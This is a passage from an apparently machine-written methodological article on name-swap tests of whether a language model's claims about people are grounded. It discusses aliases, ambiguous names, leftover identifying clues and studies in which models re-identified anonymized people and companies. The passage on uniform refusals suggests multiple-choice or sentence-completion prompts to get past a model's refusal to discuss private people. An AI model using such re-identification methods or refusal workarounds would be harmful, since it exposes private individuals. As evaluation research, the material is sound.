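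Nghiem and colleagues also compared the wording of their résumé summaries, both across names and across random seeds. They measured overlap as the number of different tokens two summaries share, divided by the number that occur in either:

gap = overlap between names − overlap between seeds

The gap was negative for every model, so changing the name altered the wording more than chance did, but the difference was small.

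### Causes and controls

| Cause | What the output looks like | Does a matched replacement remove it? | Control that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name cue | A general claim, such as a nationality, that can be confident and stable | Yes, if it carries the same cue | Use matched names, or state the cue in every prompt |
| Famous namesake | Details that fit a well-known person with the same first name or surname | Only if it keeps the shared part of the name | Change one part of the name at a time |
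| Invention that varies by name | Specific details that differ for every name and may be stable for each | No | Run the test on nonexistent people, and check the claim against records or unrelated models |
| Chance variation | A claim that comes and goes under the same name | No | Run the original prompt again, and reword it without changing the name |

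## When the test rejects a claim that is grounded

A name swap can also miss real knowledge. Suppose a model has stored the fact that Richard Feynman won the Nobel Prize in Physics, and the tester replaces his name with Marie Curie's. The model repeats the claim because it is true of Curie too, and the test classifies it as a template even though the model has stored the fact about both people.

### Attributes that the replacements share

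How badly this distorts the result depends on how common the attribute is among the replacements. Suppose that the model mentions the prize in 95% of its answers about laureates and 1% of its answers about other physicists. If a share *q* of the replacements are laureates, Feynman's score is

*G* = ln [0.95 / (0.95*q* + 0.01(1 − *q*))]

| Share of laureates (*q*) | Average probability for replacements | *G* | Chance that 19 random replacements include a laureate |
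|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.010 | 4.6 | 0% |
| 1% | 0.019 | 3.9 | 17% |
| 10% | 0.104 | 2.2 | 86% |
| 50% | 0.480 | 0.7 | Almost 100% |
| 100% | 0.950 | 0.0 | 100% |

The model has the same information about Feynman in every row. The last column matters to a tester who ranks the names, because a tie between Feynman and a single laureate among 19 replacements raises the *p*-value from 0.05 to 0.10.

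Making the claim more specific usually solves the problem. The claim that Feynman won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1965 for work on quantum electrodynamics becomes false when Curie's name replaces his, though it stays true for Julian Schwinger and Sin-Itiro Tomonaga, who shared the prize.

If the tester wants to keep the general claim, two groups of replacements work better than one. One group could contain Nobel laureates and the other equally famous physicists who never won, such as Lise Meitner and Stephen Hawking. A model that relied on a template for famous physicists would mention the prize about equally often for both groups. If the model mentions it almost only for the laureates, it has information about who won, and its claim about Feynman is probably grounded too.

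### Clues that remain after the swap

If a tester changes "Astrid Lindgren, who created Pippi Longstocking" to "Margit Sandell, who created Pippi Longstocking", the model may still write that the author was born near Vimmerby.

Philosophers call this *overdetermination*, where an effect has several causes and each would have been enough by itself. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains it with a standard example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and it shatters. Either rock would have broken the bottle without the other, so someone who removes one rock at a time will conclude that neither caused the damage.

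Mueller is concerned with experiments that switch off one part of a model at a time. The effects of different parts of a large language model often add up, so each part still makes a visible difference, and Mueller knew of no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination inside these models. But a prompt can easily include two clues that each identify the same person.

Mueller recommends changing several causes together and testing in both directions, by adding causes as well as removing them. For Lindgren, this requires four prompts. The following probabilities of "born near Vimmerby" are invented:

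| Name in the prompt | Book mentioned | Book not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Astrid Lindgren | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Margit Sandell | 0.70 | 0.002 |

Swapping the name but keeping the book gives a *G* of ln(0.80/0.70), or 0.13, so the claim looks like a template. Removing only the book also has little effect. Removing both the name and the book gives a *G* of ln(0.80/0.002), or 6.0. Adding either one back restores the claim, so either is enough on its own to produce it.

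### Models that restore the original name

Sometimes a model's output shows that it has used such a clue. Steen and Markert changed the first names in news articles but kept the surnames, and found that some summaries still contained the original name. In other cases, the article gave only a surname and the model supplied the first name from memory.

Llama 2 13B summarized 13,660 altered articles. Its summaries included the name Erich Honecker 74 times and Mikhail Gorbachev 53 times where the altered article did not contain the full name. In total, it added at least 580 such names, about four for every 100 summaries. The researchers checked the names by hand and could explain most of them in these two ways.

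The surname is an obvious clue in these articles. When Steen and Markert changed the surnames too, the added names were still mostly men's. That result doesn't show how much the surnames had contributed, because it concerns the mix of names rather than how often the models restored them.

When the model restores the original name, the tester can at least see that it recognized the person. But if it writes about "Margit Sandell" throughout and gives Lindgren's birthplace, the output doesn't show where the claim came from.

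### How often models identify an anonymous subject

*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) suggests that this problem is common. Wen and Li had a model write 822 interviews based on public information about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. They removed names and other direct identifiers, then asked models to name each interviewee. Without web search, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash correctly named 15% to 28% of the interviewees, so they must have relied on stored knowledge. GPT-4.1 Mini, an older model, named 2.8%.

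Wen and Li also replaced details in 143 of the interviews with plausible false ones. Average accuracy across 12 setups, most of them with web search, fell from 75.1% to 34.2%. But several models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and kept their original candidate. A model might also treat a swapped name as an error if everything else in the prompt points to Lindgren.

These interviewees all had a public presence online, so the figures would probably be lower for most people. The researchers also explicitly asked for identifications, which is not part of a name swap. However, *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that models with access to outside evidence sometimes linked clues to a real person during ordinary tasks, though they did so more often when asked.

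Companies are also easy to recognize. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, replaced names, dates and numbers in transcripts of companies' earnings calls with placeholders. GPT-4o-mini still named 66.88% of the companies. The calls in their main sample took place after the model's training data ended, so the model can't have memorized those transcripts and must have recognized the companies from the remaining text.

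In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) masked company names, people, dates and price movements in news about large American companies, then asked models to identify each company from four candidates in the same sector and size group. Commercial models chose correctly in 62% to 74% of 400 cases. An open model called Laya scored 32%, close to the 28% expected from guessing based only on how much news each company gets.

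Some of the correct answers must have been lucky guesses. If a model recognizes a share *k* of the companies and guesses the rest with 28% accuracy, its overall accuracy is *k* + 0.28(1 − *k*). Accuracies of 62% and 74% then correspond to recognizing about 47% and 64% of the companies.

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, also report that models reconstruct masked names and dates from little context. But some material contains few clues. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) describes a stock-trading test in which models received figures such as returns and volatility, but not the stock's symbol or the date. Ten attempts at identification recovered both in at most 1.5% of cases. Recovering both is harder than recovering the stock alone, so this rate isn't directly comparable with the others.

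### Checking for clues and removing them

A tester can adapt the multiple-choice question to a name swap by changing the name and then asking the model, in a separate conversation, whether the text really describes Lindgren or one of three similar authors. The alternatives have to be equally plausible. Dehkordi and colleagues found that with randomly chosen companies, a guess based on the amount of news would have scored 36% instead of 28%. If the model picks Lindgren clearly more often than such a guess would, the prompt still contains a clue.

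Software alone may not find all the clues to a person's identity. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes using software to replace names throughout a model's training text with placeholders. The software missed 10% to 13% of the mentions, probably rare names in particular, and some descriptions could still fit only one person.

Wu and colleagues also used a model to anonymize transcripts more thoroughly. The model masked each transcript, tried to identify the company, and paraphrased the text if it succeeded, for up to three rounds. This reduced the share of companies that GPT-4o-mini could name from 66.88% to 9.04%.

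Anonymization can remove information that a claim legitimately depends on. Wu and colleagues give the example of a company laying off 10,000 employees. This is a bad sign for a struggling retailer but may be a good one for a profitable technology company. The two announcements look the same once the name and number are masked.

They measured this loss by having GPT-4o-mini predict which companies would have their credit rating lowered. When the model's risk score was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a downgrade was 6.1 points higher with the original transcripts, 4.7 points with placeholders and 4.9 points with the more thorough method. In this task, the more thorough method lost no more predictive power than placeholders did.

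In a name swap, replacing a clue is better than deleting it. Changing *Pippi Longstocking* to the invented *The Lighthouse Summer* removes the link to Lindgren but still presents the person as the author of a children's book. If the tester deletes the mention of the book, a claim may disappear because the text no longer indicates that the person writes for children.

### The same person under another name

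A model may store a fact but produce it for only one form of the name. Nishida and colleagues tested this with RedirectQA, a dataset based on Wikipedia's redirects, which send readers from an alternative name to the main article. It contains 14,672 facts and 15,888 pairs of questions. The questions in each pair ask for the same fact, one using the article's title and the other an alternative name.

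The examples below show answers from Pythia-12B:

| Question | Usual name | Answer | Other name | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | David Guetta | DJ (right) | Jack Back | Actor (wrong) |
| Sport | José García Castro | Baseball (wrong) | Pepillo II | Soccer (right) |
| City of birth | J. M. Coetzee | Cape Town (right) | J M Coetzee | Cape Town (right) |

The second row shows that the title of a Wikipedia article isn't always the name that works best for a model.

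All 13 models in the study sometimes got the fact right under one name and wrong under the other. How often this happened depended on the kind of variant:

| Kind of variant | Pairs | Example | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling variant | 4,928 | Nicolas Sarközy, for Nicolas Sarkozy | Highest |
| Common error | 2,884 | Christian Ronaldo, for Cristiano Ronaldo | Generally in between |
| Alternative name or abbreviation | 8,667 | Stevland Hardaway Judkins, for Stevie Wonder | Lowest |

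Some pairs belong to more than one kind. Initials were especially difficult, while longer versions of a name caused fewer problems, perhaps because they often contain the familiar version. Larger models were usually more consistent. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o-mini, so the results don't show how the leading models of 2026 would do.

The 23.7% inconsistency rate for Pythia-12B, from a pilot study of 14,489 pairs, understates the problem because it counts two wrong answers as consistent. The full results are:

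| | Other name right | Other name wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual name right** | 4,285 | 2,821 |
| **Usual name wrong** | 608 | 6,775 |

When the model answered correctly under the usual name, it failed under the other name 40% of the time (2,821 of 7,106). The model may have guessed some of the correct answers from a cue in the usual name, which the other name would remove, so some failures may not involve a stored fact.

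Models don't seem to store the facts separately for each name, though. For the ten models whose training data is public, Nishida and colleagues found that accuracy rose with how often a person or thing appeared in that data under any name, even after they controlled for how often it appeared under the name in the question. The correlations were weak, at 0.20 or less, but they suggest that what a model learns under one name partly carries over to others.

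### Why an alias swap can mislead

These results make alias swaps harder to interpret. A grounded claim is supposed to stay the same when an alias replaces the person's name. But if "DJ" disappears from the model's output when "Jack Back" replaces "David Guetta", the model may have stored Guetta's occupation without connecting it to the alias. A tester could mistake this for a guess based on the sound of Guetta's name.

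An alias swap is therefore more informative when the claim survives, provided the claim isn't a template. If the claim disappears, that counts against grounding only if the model knows that both names belong to the same person.

Asking the model directly may not show whether it links the two names. When Nishida and colleagues asked Pythia-12B whether two names referred to the same thing, it said yes for only 33% of the true pairs and correctly rejected 71% of the false ones. The average is 52%, barely better than guessing. It is better to use the alias to ask for a different fact that is hard to guess, such as the title of one of Guetta's songs. If the model answers correctly, it probably links the two names.

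### Names with more than one meaning

Even the usual name can lead a model to the wrong subject. Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024), in *To Know or Not To Know?*, tested six models on 49 names that belong both to a company and to something else, such as a person, animal or place. They first confirmed that every model could describe both meanings when told which one to discuss. They then asked for a property that fits only one meaning, such as the date of birth for "Boeing", and checked which meaning the model chose:

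| Meaning that the question required | Name alone | With a hint, such as "person Boeing" |
|---|---|---|
| The one the model preferred | 85.4% | 99.0% |
| The other one | 74.5% | 85.1% |
| Average | 80.0% | 90.5% |

Across both kinds of prompt, the models chose the right meaning 85.3% of the time. No model interpreted "Boeing" as the founder, William Boeing, when asked for a date of birth without a hint. They did better with Tesla and Disney, where the person is more popular on Wikipedia than the company.

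In a name swap, a model that treats both "Boeing" and "Dell" as companies may give similar corporate descriptions for each. The tester would then conclude that the model has no information about the founders, even if it does. Using full names and stating in every version that the subject is a person should prevent most of these errors, though Mixtral replied that Boeing was not a person even with that hint.

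Asking the model to confirm its answer is a poor substitute. GPT-3.5 denied that Walt Disney was born on December 5, 1901, then gave that same date as the correct one.

### The same refusal for everyone

A model trained to say little about private people may give the same refusal whether or not it has information about them. Because the refusal stays the same when the name is swapped, a tester who treats it as an ordinary claim will give it a *G* of 0, even though the refusal doesn't show what the model has stored.

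In Wen and Li's study, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly named 96.5% of the interviewees and GPT-5.6 Terra, at its highest reasoning setting, named 95.1%. Both rates fell to zero when Wen and Li told the models not to identify the interviewees, but Gemini's web searches still returned the person's name for 62% of the interviews. This differs from a model withholding what it learned in training, because the names came from searches and the caution came from an instruction. In both cases, though, a tester who saw only the final answers couldn't tell that the model had the information.

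Refusals also reduce the amount of usable data. Suppose a model refuses 95% of the time whatever the name. When it answers, it gives a certain birthplace 80% of the time for the original person and 0.2% of the time for matched names. The overall rates are 0.04 and 0.0001, so *G* is still 6.0. But there is a 44% chance (0.96²⁰) that the claim never appears in 20 runs with the original name.

If the claim never appears under any name, the tester should record no result. Adding imaginary outputs to avoid a zero would produce a meaningless score. With no appearances in 20 outputs for the original name and none in 380 for the replacements, for example, the estimates become 1/22 and 1/382, which gives a score of 2.9.

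A different prompt may get around the refusal. The tester can offer four possible birthplaces and check whether the model chooses the right one more often than chance, or have it continue a sentence, which worked for Michael Batkin. The tester can also score the claims in partial refusals. When the models in Wen and Li's study withheld a name, 58% of their replies still described the person's work, affiliation or other distinguishing details.

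### Causes and controls for false negatives

| Cause | Symptom | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Shared attribute | A true claim survives with some replacements but not with others | Make the claim more specific, or compare people for whom it is true with people for whom it is false |
| Remaining clue | Specific facts about the original person, or even their name, appear under the new name | Change the name and the clues together, then ask the model to pick the subject from similar candidates |
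| Unfamiliar form of the name | A claim disappears in an alias swap | Check that the model can give another unguessable fact under the alias |
| Ambiguous name | The model describes a company or place instead of the person | Use the full name and state in every version that it belongs to a person |
| Uniform refusal | The model declines to answer for known and unknown names alike | Record no result, then try multiple-choice questions or sentence completion |
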